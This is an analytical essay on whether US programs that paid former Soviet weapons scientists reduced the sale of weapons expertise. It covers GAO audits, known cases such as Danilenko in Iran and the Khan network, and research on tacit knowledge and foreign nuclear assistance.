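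On the 350 jobs, the department wrote that GAO had turned down the institute's offer of more documents, and that the department had since confirmed the original figure. GAO replied that the department had never sent it the confirmation.

The department and GAO also disagreed about funding younger scientists. The department wrote that projects sometimes needed them to succeed, and that successful projects attracted the older weapons scientists. Officials at Lawrence Livermore even argued that age did not matter, because older staff pass their weapons expertise on to younger colleagues. GAO thought this reasoning naive, because American money might create the next generation of scientists to worry about if it helped a weapons institute hire graduates who would otherwise have gone to work in Germany. Neither side had data on what the younger scientists went on to do.

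### Bad aim, missing measurements and the question of effect

These audits don't prove that the programs did nothing. Showing that the money was badly aimed, or that nobody measured its effect on the sale of expertise, is different from showing that it had no effect.

The evidence that the programs were poorly targeted is strong. It comes from payment records and the programs' own rules, so it would hold even if people's declarations about themselves contained many errors. But nobody measured the programs' effect. The department counted scientists supported and jobs created, which does not show whether any sales of expertise were prevented. Its officials admitted that their performance targets were not enough to judge whether the risk had fallen.

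The audits do not show that the programs had no effect. To establish that, GAO would have had to compare how often funded and unfunded scientists sold their expertise or tried to, and it never attempted this. Ball and Gerber's survey comes closest to such a comparison and, despite its problems, suggests that the programs had some effect.

Poor targeting limits how much good a program can do, since paying people who have no weapons expertise to sell cannot prevent a sale. But about 60 percent of the money in the 97 projects GAO reviewed went to people who said they had weapons experience. The audit also came late. Many of the institute officials who said in 2007 that their scientists posed no risk also said the program had been particularly helpful in the late 1990s. They had reason to be polite about a program that had paid them, but their statements are consistent, since the program could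 have been useful in the 1990s and no longer needed by 2007.

### Why the programs drifted from redirection to engagement

In the 1990s, the United States set up five programs to move scientists who had worked on weapons of mass destruction (WMD) into permanent civilian jobs, but several of the programs ended up paying for short research projects instead. Sharon Weiner, a political scientist at American University, tried to explain how this happened in the Arms Control Association's *Retooling Efforts to Stop the Proliferation of WMD Expertise*, an article adapted from Weiner's 2011 book.

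Part of the reason was that finding a warhead designer a lasting civilian job is hard anywhere, especially in a country with little experience of markets, while signing one up for a research project is fairly easy. Congress was also often skeptical and wanted results. Managers could report that they had engaged tens of thousands of experts, whereas the number of jobs never exceeded a few thousand. Neither the science centers nor Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention kept accurate records of jobs or checked whether they still existed a few years later.

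Each department also ran its program the way it ran everything else. The Defense Department gave contracts for converting weapons factories to the lowest bidder, who often knew nothing about Russia or conversion. Russian managers who had been promised high technology got partners who made cheap consumer goods. The State Department, whose normal business is diplomacy, looked for projects that all the centers' funders could agree on rather than the scientists most likely to sell their expertise. The Department of Energy's laboratories had a large say in how the money was spent. The smaller laboratories accused the three biggest of favoring large projects that were unlikely to create jobs, and the big ones replied that the small ones had joined only to boost their budgets. Headquarters could not get the laboratories to keep more precise records.

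The programs barely coordinated. Except in some of the biological work, they never drew up a joint list of the people or institutes that mattered most, so they could not rule out paying the same scientist twice for the same work. Their staff asked separately to visit the same secret sites, which fed Russian suspicions that the Americans had come to spy. The shortage of actual jobs made those suspicions more plausible. Russia became less cooperative, which persuaded skeptics in Washington that the money was freeing Russia to spend its own on weapons.

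Weiner's account of how the programs behaved fits what GAO found, but I would put less weight on the argument that engagement led programs to bypass older weapons scientists in favor of younger ones who expected to stay in the weapons complex. In GAO's 2007 sample, only 15 percent of the people were born in 1970 or later, and a much larger share had no weapons experience to declare. Bureaucratic habits were also only part of the problem, because there were few civilian jobs to redirect anyone into. The National Research Council noted in 1996 that Russia's private sector was too weak to create much demand for new technology.

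Weiner also criticizes the auditing. GAO examined the Nuclear Cities Initiative twice in its first few years, before its projects could reasonably have produced much. After the later audit of Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention, critics pointed out that some institutes the program funded also worked on Iran's Bushehr power reactor, and wrongly claimed that the United States was paying for Iran's weapons program.

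### Iraq and Libya

The programs then moved to countries where conditions were very different. Iraq had kept many of its weapons scientists on the payroll of state companies after it stopped making chemical and biological weapons. In 2003 the American-led occupation dissolved or reorganized their employers and banned senior members of the ruling party, including senior weapons experts, from government jobs. Looters destroyed many laboratories. Insurgents were looking for weapons experts almost from the start, and in 2006 the leader of al Qaeda in Iraq publicly appealed to these experts to join.

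The State Department set up a center in Baghdad, loosely modeled on the ones in Moscow and Kyiv, with $2 million in emergency money. *Securing WMD Expertise*, by Smallwood and Liimatainen, is an insider's account of the center, though not a boastful one. Smallwood was its first executive director. The center paid its members a stipend and asked them to propose civilian projects, such as restarting a pesticide factory. It had expected $37.5 million from an Iraqi development fund and another $20 million from Washington, but received neither. Nobody asked Congress for more, partly because so many American programs had been announced that people assumed the work was well funded. Within about a year the center had more than 120 members. Iraqi ministries hired two dozen of them and universities a few more, but most stayed unemployed, and many were too frightened to look for work. For most of that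 year a single American ran the program on the ground.

Even finding the right people was difficult. Before the war, Iraq had given United Nations inspectors a list of about 500 weapons experts, but it left out some real experts and included people who had never worked on such weapons. The center got around this by recruiting the former head of the Iraqi office that drew up the list, along with about a dozen senior scientists who vetted new members. The Department of Energy often lacked this kind of local knowledge in Russia.

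The Libyan government said it would keep paying its weapons scientists, so the Department of Energy concentrated on converting facilities, for example by helping a former nuclear research center move into seawater desalination. According to GAO, the department had spent about $934,000 on Libyan projects by May 2007, of which $910,000 went to American laboratories and $24,000 was spent in Libya. The department argued that the 35 percent limit applied to the program as a whole and that Libyan scientists did not need the salaries. That is a fair defense of the low payments, but it doesn't explain why the oversight cost so much.

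### What became of the programs

In response to the 2007 audit, the Department of Energy had its intelligence office start checking the names on every project, and it decided to phase out more than 50 projects at low-priority institutes by 2010. But it dropped its targets for scientists and jobs without starting to measure results. By September 2011, according to GAO, the program's only remaining performance measure was how much money came from sources other than the US government. That figure may show whether partners value the research, but it has no obvious connection to whether anyone sells weapons expertise.

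Russia had been losing interest for years. In 2006 the deputy head of its atomic energy agency said the country no longer needed American assistance. In August 2010 President Dmitry Medvedev ordered Russia to withdraw from the Moscow center, and the withdrawal took effect in 2015. The center moved to Astana, Kazakhstan, and was still operating there in 2025.

American work with weapons experts has continued under broader programs. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes them as global, with growing activity in Africa. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Nonproliferation Programs* lists Indonesia, Iraq and Yemen among the countries where the State Department has worked to keep weapons expertise, equipment and materials from terrorists. Much of this work involves securing laboratories and detecting disease outbreaks, and finding new careers for unemployed weapons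 designers is at most a small part of it. In January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international organizations, including the Kyiv center.

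## Documented sales and offers of weapons expertise

The surveys asked about intentions and the auditors checked payrolls, so neither could show whether anyone had sold weapons expertise. The evidence on that comes from nuclear inspectors, journalists, governments and, in one case, a scientist's memoir. There are few well-documented cases, and people still argue about the best known of them.

### Vyacheslav Danilenko in Iran

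Danilenko worked for nearly thirty years at Chelyabinsk-70 (now Snezhinsk), one of the two main Soviet nuclear weapons design centers. He belonged to a group that studied the physics of explosions, and in the early 1960s he helped develop a way to make microscopic diamonds, known as nanodiamonds, with explosives. He left in 1989 or 1991, moved to Ukraine and went into the nanodiamond business.

The redirection programs wanted this kind of career for weapons scientists, but by the mid-1990s Danilenko was short of money. *Iran's Work and Foreign Assistance on a Multipoint Initiation System* (Albright, Brannan and colleagues, 2011) describes his dealings with Iran, using documents of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects countries' nuclear sites. In mid-1995 Danilenko contacted the Iranian embassy and offered his expertise on nanodiamonds. At the end of the year he heard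 from Seyed Abbas Shahmoradi, the head of Iran's Physics Research Center, and the two signed a contract. Albright and his co-authors, who worked at the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington think tank, believe that Shahmoradi was running secret work on nuclear weapons. Iran told the IAEA that the center existed to prepare for nuclear attacks and accidents.

Danilenko faced few obstacles. He had left the weapons complex before the Western programs existed, he lived in Ukraine, where Russian travel restrictions presumably did not apply to him, and he was selling something with a real civilian use. The Washington Post found no evidence that the Russian government knew what he was doing, according to Iran Times' *IAEA says Iran tinkers with bomb*.

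The case became widely known in November 2011, when a report on Iran described an unnamed "foreign expert" (IAEA, 2011). The agency had "strong indications" that his work had helped Iran develop an explosives system that could be used in a nuclear weapon. A member state had told the agency that he had spent much of his career working on this technology in his own country's nuclear weapons program. The agency had met him and had confirmed through three separate routes that he was in Iran from about 1996 to about 2002. He was "ostensibly" there to help make nanodiamonds, but he also lectured on explosion physics.

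An expert's "work" could mean advice he gave in Iran or papers that Iranian engineers read. Albright and colleagues report that the agency saw a "remarkable similarity" between a measuring technique in one of Danilenko's papers and one in the material about Iran's experiments. This similarity is good evidence that his ideas reached the Iranian project, but the engineers could have read them in a journal.

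Albright and his co-authors also argue that Iran probably could not have designed such a sophisticated system alone, and that a man in Shahmoradi's position was unlikely to care much about diamonds. They add that every scientist they knew of who had made an important contribution to a secret nuclear program had begun by offering something more innocent. This last argument is weak because they looked only at scientists who ended up helping such programs, which leaves out any who offered innocent help and never went further.

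The journalist Gareth Porter rejected the whole account in *IAEA's 'Soviet Nuclear Scientist' Never Worked on Weapons*. He wrote that Danilenko had worked only on nanodiamonds since the start of his career, and that Iran had a serious nanotechnology program that could use his expertise. According to Porter, the claim that Danilenko had worked on weapons came from a single IAEA member state, almost certainly Israel, which had assumed that anyone at Chelyabinsk-70 worked on warheads.

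Porter was right that the agency had published little evidence, but "solely" goes too far. In *Vyacheslav Danilenko*, a reply from Albright's institute, Gorwitz found papers by Danilenko from 1987 and 1989 on explosions and how to measure them, not on diamonds. Danilenko has also never said what else he worked on at his own institute after the first diamond experiments. But Gorwitz concedes that open sources do not show how much Danilenko shared with the Iranians.

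Danilenko told RFE/RL that the IAEA's description of him was "black PR" and that he understood "absolutely nothing in nuclear physics". This does not really answer the charge, which was about explosives. He did not deny that his Soviet work was highly classified or that he had lectured Iranian students about detonation. According to Arab News, he told the agency that he had thought he was only helping with civilian engineering, but that he could not rule out that Iran had used his information for something else.

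Iran allegedly installed a large steel chamber for explosives tests at its Parchin military site in 2000. Diplomats quoted by the Associated Press said Danilenko's son-in-law had told the IAEA that Danilenko directly supervised its construction. This account is third-hand, and Albright and his co-authors acknowledge that the agency did not say in its report what role, if any, he had in the chamber. Global Issues' *Ex-Inspector Rejects IAEA Iran Bomb Test Chamber Claim* (2011) points to a contradiction in the case against him: one diplomat called the chamber much too big for making nanodiamonds, but the agency had linked its design to a paper Danilenko had published.

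Critics also doubted the underlying documents. Iran called them forgeries, and Global Issues' *History of Key Document in IAEA Probe Suggests Israeli Forgery* (2014) made a similar argument about the document describing the explosives experiments. The agency considered its information credible overall, partly because more than ten countries had contributed to it.

The IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015) was more cautious about Danilenko than the agency's first account. It stated that Iran "could have benefitted" from the foreign expert. Iran confirmed that he had been in the country from 1996 to 2001 but said he had worked on nanodiamonds. The agency did conclude that Iran had coordinated work relevant to a nuclear weapon until the end of 2003, and that the evidence did not support Iran's explanation of the building at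 Parchin.

In 2018 Israel seized a large part of Iran's nuclear archive. *Shock Wave Generator for Iran's Nuclear Weapons Program* (Albright and Heinonen, 2019) then called help from at least one former member of the Soviet weapons program "key". Heinonen had been in charge of the IAEA's inspections. But further down, the article says only that Iran "appears" to have had such help, and supports this with the IAEA's 2015 statement. The archive makes it much more likely that Iran was working on a weapon, but it adds less to the case that Danilenko contributed.

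It is well established that Danilenko, a veteran of a Soviet weapons institute, spent about five years in Iran and taught explosion physics there. Some of what he knew probably reached the weapons project, though nobody has shown that he intended this or that it saved Iran much time. He could have been both the diamond specialist Porter describes and the weapons expert Albright describes, because the same skills served both purposes. A reviewer who looked only at his contract would have seen a civilian project.

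### Biologists who offered and biologists who refused

Desperate for work, Igor Domaradskij, a founder of the main Soviet biological weapons program, offered his services to the Chinese embassy in Moscow in March 1992 and to the president of Kalmykia, a republic inside Russia, in May 1993. Neither replied, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia*, which takes the story from Domaradskij's 1995 memoir. Shalkovskyi (2002), in *An Analysis of the Brain Drain Phenomenon*, a master's thesis by a Ukrainian diplomat, writes that Domaradskij also approached the North Korean embassy, which other accounts of the memoir do not mention. Shalkovskyi also writes that the Russian authorities did not learn of the offers until 1996, which would be after Domaradskij had published them.

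The evidence for Domaradskij's offer to the Chinese is fairly strong, since few people would invent something so embarrassing about themselves. Nothing stopped him from making it. The Moscow science center did not open until 1994, and even in 1996 only 4 percent of its projects involved former biological weapons specialists. The sale failed because the buyer either was not interested or did not trust a stranger who walked in with such an offer.

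For *Iranians, Bioweapons in Mind, Lure Needy Ex-Soviet Scientists*, a New York Times investigation, Miller and Broad (1998) interviewed more than a dozen former weapons biologists who had been in contact with Iranians. Iranian officials had approached dozens of scientists and offered as much as $5,000 a month to people who earned far less than that in a year. Most refused, but at least five went to work in Iran, according to their colleagues, and others took contracts to do research for Iran without leaving Russia.

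An approach typically began with a call from a Russian colleague or a faxed letter from an Iranian one. A visit followed, with vague talk of cooperation and hints of a lot of money. Invitations to Tehran and more direct questions came later. Only two of the scientists had been explicitly asked to help with biological weapons. Iran had first tried the leading weapons laboratories, mostly without success, and then turned to smaller institutes. One of these, near Moscow, had once developed crop diseases as weapons, and its staff had fallen from 1,200 to 276 in seven years.

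A crop expert there, Yuri Spiridonov, met a five-man delegation in 1997. Only half of them seemed to be scientists, and some of their questions about biological warfare troubled him. He declined to go to Tehran, partly because he feared damaging his growing ties with Western scientists and companies. Valery Lipkin, a biochemist at another institute, kept asking what he would do in Tehran and never got an answer. He also refused, after a friend at the science ministry warned him that an Iranian visa in his passport would not help him work with Americans.

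Other people at these institutes may have chosen differently. Three of Spiridonov's colleagues visited Tehran. According to Issues in Science and Technology, the Moscow newspaper Kommersant later reported that the institute's director had led a delegation there in 1998 and passed on information about using plant diseases to destroy crops. Shalkovskyi writes that Lipkin could not rule out that some of his staff had accepted Iranian offers.

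The Russian government did not consistently try to keep weapons scientists away from potential buyers. In May 1997 it sponsored a biotechnology fair in Tehran, and more than 100 leading biologists from former weapons institutes attended. Under a 1992 agreement with Russia, Syria set up a center for environmental protection that also researched defenses against chemical weapons. Three of the Russians there had reportedly worked on a Soviet nerve agent program.

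The evidence that Iran was recruiting is good, because many scientists independently described similar approaches. The evidence about what Iran gained is much weaker. Colleagues said that two of the five scientists who went had taken teaching work, and the other three came from an institute in Moldova that had no heat or electricity. Nobody has shown that any of the five worked on weapons, and Iran said that its foreign scientists did only peaceful research. The scientists who refused gave their reasons to American reporters while American grants were on offer, so they had reason to present themselves well.

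### Iranian students in St. Petersburg

A country can also send its own people abroad to learn weapons skills. Baltic State Technical University in St. Petersburg ran a training program for Iranian students, and the United States repeatedly protested that they were learning missile technology. Russia's security service closed the program in July 1998 on national security grounds, according to Parrish and Robinson.

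The closure is solid evidence that the program existed and that Russian officials considered it a risk, or at least not worth the quarrel with Washington, but it does not show what the students had learned. The restriction eventually worked, perhaps because a university course is hard to hide and a foreign government can identify the institution to complain about. The grant programs did not help, since they paid researchers to do civilian projects and had not focused on technical universities. Researchers from Parrish and Robinson's center spoke to faculty at another university, in Moscow, which Western sources had accused of training Iranian missile specialists, and found that the faculty knew little about nonproliferation.

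The security service also admitted that month that two Russian missile companies had sent employees to work in Iran with falsified documents to get around travel restrictions. Because the employers were selling the expertise, grants to the employees would have done little to stop them if their managers had told them to go.

### The Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a metallurgist who ran Pakistan's main laboratory for enriching uranium, made the largest known sale of weapons expertise. For well over a decade, he and a group of middlemen sold nuclear technology abroad. Poverty cannot explain the sales, because Khan had a government salary, a large staff and the status of a national hero.

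The IAEA describes several dealings by the group, which it calls only a "clandestine nuclear supply network". In 1987 the network's intermediaries gave Iran one handwritten page that offered help with enrichment and mentioned related equipment. Iran also received a package of technical information that included 15 pages on making parts of a nuclear weapon, which Iran says it never requested. In 1990 the network made Iraq an unsolicited offer of information on enrichment and on manufacturing weapons. Libya received a larger package that included details on designing and building a weapon.

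Khan's network could sell a customer designs, equipment and advice together, because Khan controlled a working program, its drawings and its foreign suppliers. Danilenko could offer Iran only what he knew, so Iran had to find the equipment and materials elsewhere. Khan's network also advertised, and its offers to Iran and Iraq look like sales pitches, with extras that the customer had not asked for.

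A grant would not have changed Khan's mind. His own government's supervision should have stopped him, but it failed, either through negligence or because some officials approved. Outsiders ended the business. In 2003 Western governments intercepted a shipment of enrichment equipment on its way to Libya, which then gave up its weapons program and let inspectors see what it had bought. Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004.

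The evidence of a sale is much firmer here than in Danilenko's case. Iran admitted the contacts, Pakistan confirmed that it had a document identical to Iran's 15 pages, and a member of the network gave the IAEA an interview. Investigators also found copies of the documents from Libya on computers seized from leading members of the network. But this evidence doesn't show that Iran used the weapon design information, and in 2015 the IAEA found no sign that Iran had done any work directly traceable to it.

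### Why so few sales are known

These cases are good evidence about routes and motives. Sellers walked into embassies, buyers toured institutes, and universities and companies sold expertise as organizations. Money mattered to Danilenko and Domaradskij, though both also wanted to go on working in their field. The cases cannot show how often sales happen, because nobody can list the ones that stayed secret. The number of known cases depends on two things:

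known sales = actual sales × share of sales that somebody detects.

Five known sales could mean ten actual ones if half come to light, or 500 if one in a hundred does.

The number of known attempts to smuggle nuclear and radioactive materials depends heavily on detection. Parrish and Robinson report that Russian customs officers caught about five attempts in 1995, by Russian experts' estimate, and about 100 in 1998. Smuggling may have increased, but customs officials attributed the rise to new detectors. Even for materials, the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Smuggling and International Terrorism* warns that the observed market may not be the real one. Detectors cannot pick up expertise at all. The Acronym Institute has asked why governments built an international inspection system for nuclear material and almost nothing comparable for weapons knowledge.

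The known cases are also a skewed sample. Danilenko's came to light because inspectors were already investigating Iran, and the details of Khan's sales to Libya emerged because Libya gave up its weapons program. Domaradskij disclosed his own case. The record would probably never include a scientist who helped a country that no inspector visited, or someone who copied and sold an old production manual, which Issues in Science and Technology described as a serious danger with biological weapons.

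Other errors overstate what happened, because people exaggerate stories as they repeat them. Shalkovskyi cites the New York Times report when claiming that the five biologists in Iran were among the best in the Russian program, but that claim is not in the report. An article from the Hoover Institution counts at least 26 foreign specialists in Iranian defense organizations and a medical research institute. Similar claims elsewhere come from an Iranian opposition group, which had an interest in making the government look dangerous.

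The conditions for a busy market seemed to be in place, since Iran was offering up to $5,000 a month while a Moscow center grant paid about $400 to $700. If few sales took place, something must explain why. Parachini and colleagues argue in their RAND briefing that a simple model of supply and demand misses the barriers and disincentives that kept the number of cases low. The interviews with biologists support this. Spiridonov and Lipkin turned down the higher offer because they distrusted the visitors and risked losing their Western connections. Few Russians wanted to leave their families for an unfamiliar country, and the security service could still stop people from traveling.

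These can be seen as raising the price at which a scientist will sell. A grant of $700 a month cannot outbid $5,000, but it can raise that price by giving a scientist a career and a reputation that a trip to Tehran would put at risk. Two men who were willing to talk to reporters are thin evidence for this, but the idea fits Ball and Gerber's finding that scientists with Western grants were less willing to go than those with Russian grants.

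The RAND argument also depends on the assumption that few sales took place, but there may have been more than the few that are known. The barriers it relies on mostly deter people from emigrating or from doing something they recognize as weapons work. They would have done much less to stop a scientist who helped by email from home, or one who believed, as Danilenko says he did, that the work was civilian.

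## Histories of weapons programs: how much did outside expertise help?

If scientists secretly sold weapons expertise, some buyers should have come closer to a weapon. How much closer depends on absorption, the last of the five steps in a sale. Researchers who have studied weapons programs from the inside mostly conclude that know-how is very hard to buy, while several who have compared many countries find that foreign help makes a country much more likely to acquire nuclear weapons. Much of this disagreement comes from what each group counted as help, because a foreign government can supply far more than a single scientist.

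### Know-how that stays with people

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that tacit knowledge, which has to pass from person to person, is crucial to designing nuclear weapons. They defined explicit knowledge as whatever people can put into words or symbols, so that it can be "stored, copied and transferred by impersonal means" (quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*). They reasoned that if designers stopped working and trained no successors, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense become uninvented, and a country that wanted them again would have to redo some of the original inventing.

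They based this on the history of how nuclear weapons spread and on designers' recollections of their work. The recollections may be biased, since few experts think someone could learn their job from a manual, and weapons designers in 1995 had budgets to defend. But if the argument is even partly right, a weapons scientist who stops practicing becomes less useful to a buyer every year. A program that kept scientists from selling their expertise for a decade might then have achieved most of its purpose.

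Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biological weapons programs at George Mason University, makes a similar argument about biology in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2015). According to the publisher's summary, developing these weapons is slow and expensive, and rarely achieves what was expected, however much a government invests.

### What a hired scientist can bring

In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, which also disputes recent fears about AI, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley classifies tacit knowledge by who holds it. Individuals build up personal knowledge over years of practice. Some of it is unconscious, so an experienced technician may do something essential without realizing it and would never think to write it down. Others can learn it only by working alongside the technician for a long time.

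A team that has worked on one project for years also knows things that no single member fully knows. One person may know how a material behaves and another how a machine behaves, and together they know what to do when both go wrong. If the team breaks up, most of this knowledge disappears. Finally, an organization's established ways of dividing up work, checking results and passing problems along affect whether people learn from each other at all.

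A scientist who takes a job abroad alone brings only personal knowledge. A team's shared knowledge moves only if its members move together, so the missile experts from Miass who boarded a plane for Pyongyang in 1992 would probably have been worth more to North Korea than the same number of people hired separately. Most of the organization's knowledge stays behind, though a senior manager could presumably rebuild some of it.

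Even personal knowledge takes time to pass on. A scientist who answers questions by email from home sends mostly explicit knowledge. That could be enough for a buyer whose skilled staff are stuck on one problem. It would help much less if the buyer were starting from nothing and also needed many things that no adviser can bring. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, lists some of what a nuclear program requires, including enriched uranium or plutonium, processing plants, several kinds of specialist, a test site, and institutions able to manage a large construction project.

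### Stepnogorsk

The Soviet Union assigned a plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, to produce an anthrax weapon that an institute in Russia had designed. The institute sent extensive written protocols and samples. According to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, the staff at Stepnogorsk still could not make the weapon until a team from the institute came and worked beside them. Adapting the process to the plant's equipment, local conditions and staff skills then took three more years of experiments and tests. It took five years in all to achieve production, and the result differed from the original weapon. Another facility also needed the designers on site before it could produce a smallpox weapon from a Russian institute.

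A foreign buyer would usually have had a harder time. Both Soviet facilities worked for the same government, the designers were free to help, and nobody at the plant had to hide the project from that government. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that most secret programs start with little relevant expertise and organize their work to avoid detection in ways that make it harder for staff to learn. However, some buyers would settle for less than the industrial-scale production the Soviet military wanted.

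The case also supports the people who worried about brain drain in 1992, though it is often told as reassurance, because visitors succeeded where the protocols failed. If documents had been enough, anyone with a copy could have done without the scientists, and it would have mattered little where they went. Because their know-how was hard to write down, it was worth paying the scientists to stay at home, particularly those who could have left as a group.

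### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group, had plenty of money, its own laboratories and members with university training in science. In the early 1990s it tried to make biological weapons and attempted several attacks with them, but caused no known casualties. In March 1995 it released sarin, a nerve agent, in the Tokyo subway and killed more than a dozen people. Since the group killed with a chemical weapon, a lack of money or determination cannot explain why it failed with biological ones.

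Missing skills are the usual explanation for the failure of Aum's biological weapons program, and probably a large part of the truth. But Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also names Aum among the programs in which the mere threat of an inspection or police activity interrupted the work. Such a threat can make people move equipment or destroy documents and stocks. The group's biologists had learned their science at universities rather than in a state weapons program. Its failure is therefore evidence that money and a general scientific education are not enough, but it doesn't show what an experienced weapons biologist would have added.

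### Why later nuclear projects did worse

Nuclear programs offer more cases to compare. In *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, Hymans (2013) counted 17 projects in which a country's top leaders had clearly committed to building a bomb. All seven that began before 1970 succeeded, after about seven years on average. Of the ten that began later, only three had succeeded by 2013, and they took about 17 years. (Hymans treated Iran's as undecided.) If knowledge were the main obstacle, we would expect the later projects to have done better, since much of the science had become public by then and sensitive technology was for sale on the black market.

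Hymans blames management. The early projects mostly let scientists and engineers control their own work, while in many later ones government leaders interfered in technical decisions and promoted loyal people over competent ones. Money does not explain the difference, because the countries that failed started out richer, with an average income per person of $5,520 against $3,773 for those that succeeded. Iraq spent about a billion dollars over nearly a decade and produced only tiny quantities of enriched uranium, none of it highly enriched. Its project had come to depend on unreliable foreign suppliers who took advantage of it.

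With only 17 cases, other explanations are hard to rule out. Most of the early projects were in industrialized countries, which had engineers and factories as well as better-run bureaucracies. Hymans also accepts that foreign help can make a well-managed project go much faster. But a scientist who sold expertise to a badly run program might have been paid for years without bringing a bomb much closer.

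### Countries that received help

Kroenig (2009), in *Importing the Bomb*, looked for the effect of foreign help across 156 countries from 1945 to 2000. He counted only "sensitive" assistance, meaning help designing or building nuclear weapons, supplies of significant quantities of weapons-grade fissile material, or help building plants that could produce it. Twelve countries received such assistance. Nine countries acquired nuclear weapons in this period, including three of those twelve (China, Israel and Pakistan).

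The analysis uses a hazard model, which estimates a country's risk of acquiring the bomb in a given year if it has not done so yet, and how each factor multiplies that risk. After allowing for income, industry, rivalries, alliances, type of government and trade, the coefficient for sensitive assistance was 2.093. To turn this into a change in risk, we raise the constant *e* (about 2.718) to that power:

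risk with assistance ÷ risk without = *e*^2.093 ≈ 8.1.

This is the 711 percent increase that Kroenig reports. The estimate is very imprecise, since the standard error implies a 95 percent confidence interval from about 2.3 to 28 times the risk. The baseline risk in any one year was tiny.

The result depends on very few countries. It stayed statistically significant when Kroenig removed China, Israel or Pakistan one at a time, but not when any two were removed, because that leaves only one country that received help and then got the bomb. The article's case study of Egypt also conflicts with its data set. Kroenig writes that Egypt made little progress because it failed to find a supplier, but the data set lists Egypt as having received French help with plutonium reprocessing from 1980.

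*Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009) is a much broader study, covering more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received peaceful assistance were more likely to start weapons programs and more likely to succeed, especially if they also faced a security threat. Fuhrmann concluded that even help that suppliers regard as harmless, such as training scientists, raises the risk of proliferation. This may partly explain where aspiring nuclear states found their staff if they were not hiring unemployed Soviet scientists, a question raised in the Physics Today article. They could have sent their own people abroad to learn under a civilian agreement.

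In Kroenig's data, however, countries that had received foreign help with building a research or power reactor were, if anything, less likely to acquire nuclear weapons. Kroenig suggests that they may have given up the option of building nuclear weapons in return for the help, an exchange the Non-Proliferation Treaty was designed to encourage. *Supply to Deny* (Gibbons 2019) supports this with case studies of how governments decided to join the treaty and similar agreements. After India's nuclear test in 1974, most major suppliers helped only countries that joined, and the offer of help persuaded some to join.

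In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, Miller (2017) found that countries with nuclear energy programs were not significantly more likely to seek nuclear weapons, or to succeed if they tried. Such programs train scientists and engineers who could work on a bomb, but they also attract scrutiny from foreign intelligence agencies and inspectors, and give the country more to lose from sanctions. Civilian help may therefore make a weapon technically easier to build but politically harder to pursue, with the balance varying from country to country.

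Miller also reviews a study by Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow of the projects through which the IAEA helps its members use nuclear technology. They counted each country's projects on reactors and on finding and preparing nuclear fuel, then estimated the chance that it had an active weapons program between 1972 and 2000. The average country had 0.7 such projects in a year. Raising that to 4.1 increased the estimated chance of a weapons program from 0.14 to 0.75 percent, which is about five times as high but still small. When they included the agency's projects in the analysis, neither Kroenig's measure of assistance nor Fuhrmann's had a statistically significant effect. But their data covered fewer years, and they studied whether countries had a weapons program rather than whether they got a bomb.

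### Countries that want weapons also look for help

A government that has decided to build a bomb will look for foreign suppliers. It would then appear in the data as a country that received help and later got weapons, even if the help had made no difference. Ball and Gerber's comparison of grant holders with other scientists had the same weakness.

To address this, Kroenig compared only the 18 countries that had weapons programs, all of which presumably wanted the bomb. Assistance still multiplied the risk by about 4.4, but the confidence interval runs from 1.1 to 17, so the true effect could be small. He also matched observations of countries that had received help with similar ones of countries that had not, which produced an even larger estimate. But matching cannot account for how determined a government was, because no data set records that. Suppliers also chose whom to help, and Kroenig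 found in related work that they favored countries with which they shared an enemy. A country with a dangerous enemy has its own reasons to want a bomb.

Brown and Kaplow found that countries with more of the relevant IAEA projects were more likely to start a weapons program even three years later, though the evidence for this was weaker than for a one-year gap. Among countries that already had programs, the link disappeared after three years. They inferred that aid encourages some governments to start programs, and that governments with programs then seek more aid. The inference that aid encourages governments to start is shaky, because a government can want a bomb for years before it authorizes a program or does anything visible.

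Still, help on the scale that some countries received probably had some effect. Between 1958 and 1965 France built Israel a large reactor and a plant for extracting plutonium, trained its scientists, gave it a weapon design and let it send observers to French nuclear tests. Chinese technicians stayed in Pakistan until an enrichment facility they had helped with was fully operational. In China's own program, Kroenig credits Soviet plant components and training, while Hymans credits Nie Rongzhen, the general who ran the project and left technical decisions to the experts. Both could be right, because the training would have helped less under a manager who ignored the people trained.

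### Prevented sales and sales that would have failed

The details of the cross-national studies mostly fit the argument about tacit knowledge, though the studies are sometimes taken as a rebuttal of it. In Kroenig's best cases, recipients got equipment, designs and training together, and often people who stayed until things worked. Stepnogorsk needed much the same. Even with this help, success was far from certain. Only three of Kroenig's twelve recipients had the bomb by 2000, and North Korea became the fourth in 2006. Some of the others, such as Japan, were not trying to build one, but Iraq and Libya were, and both failed.

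None of these studies measured what a single hired scientist contributes. Kroenig's data set doesn't cover private consultants like Danilenko, and it treats Khan's sales as assistance from the Pakistani state. The histories suggest that one scientist would usually help modestly, perhaps by saving a competent program some time on a particular problem, and would do little for a buyer that lacked the staff or equipment to use the advice. Danilenko's help may have been close to the best case for a buyer, since Iran had its own engineers who could use his advice, yet Iran's coordinated weapons work ended without a bomb.

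It follows that two questions about the grant programs need separate answers:

weapons prevented = sales prevented × share of those sales that would have led to a weapon.

Suppose the grants stopped 100 sales of expertise, and one in 50 would have made the difference between a weapon and no weapon. The programs would then have prevented two weapons. These numbers are invented, but the histories suggest that the share of sales that would have mattered was small. If so, the programs deserve little credit for the fact that no country is known to have built a bomb with hired Soviet scientists, because that would probably have been true even if many more of them had gone abroad.

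Few sales of expertise are known, which may be partly because expertise is hard to use and a sale that did not help the buyer is less likely to be discovered. If few sales took place, that difficulty does not explain why, since Iran recruited biologists without any assurance that it could use what they knew.

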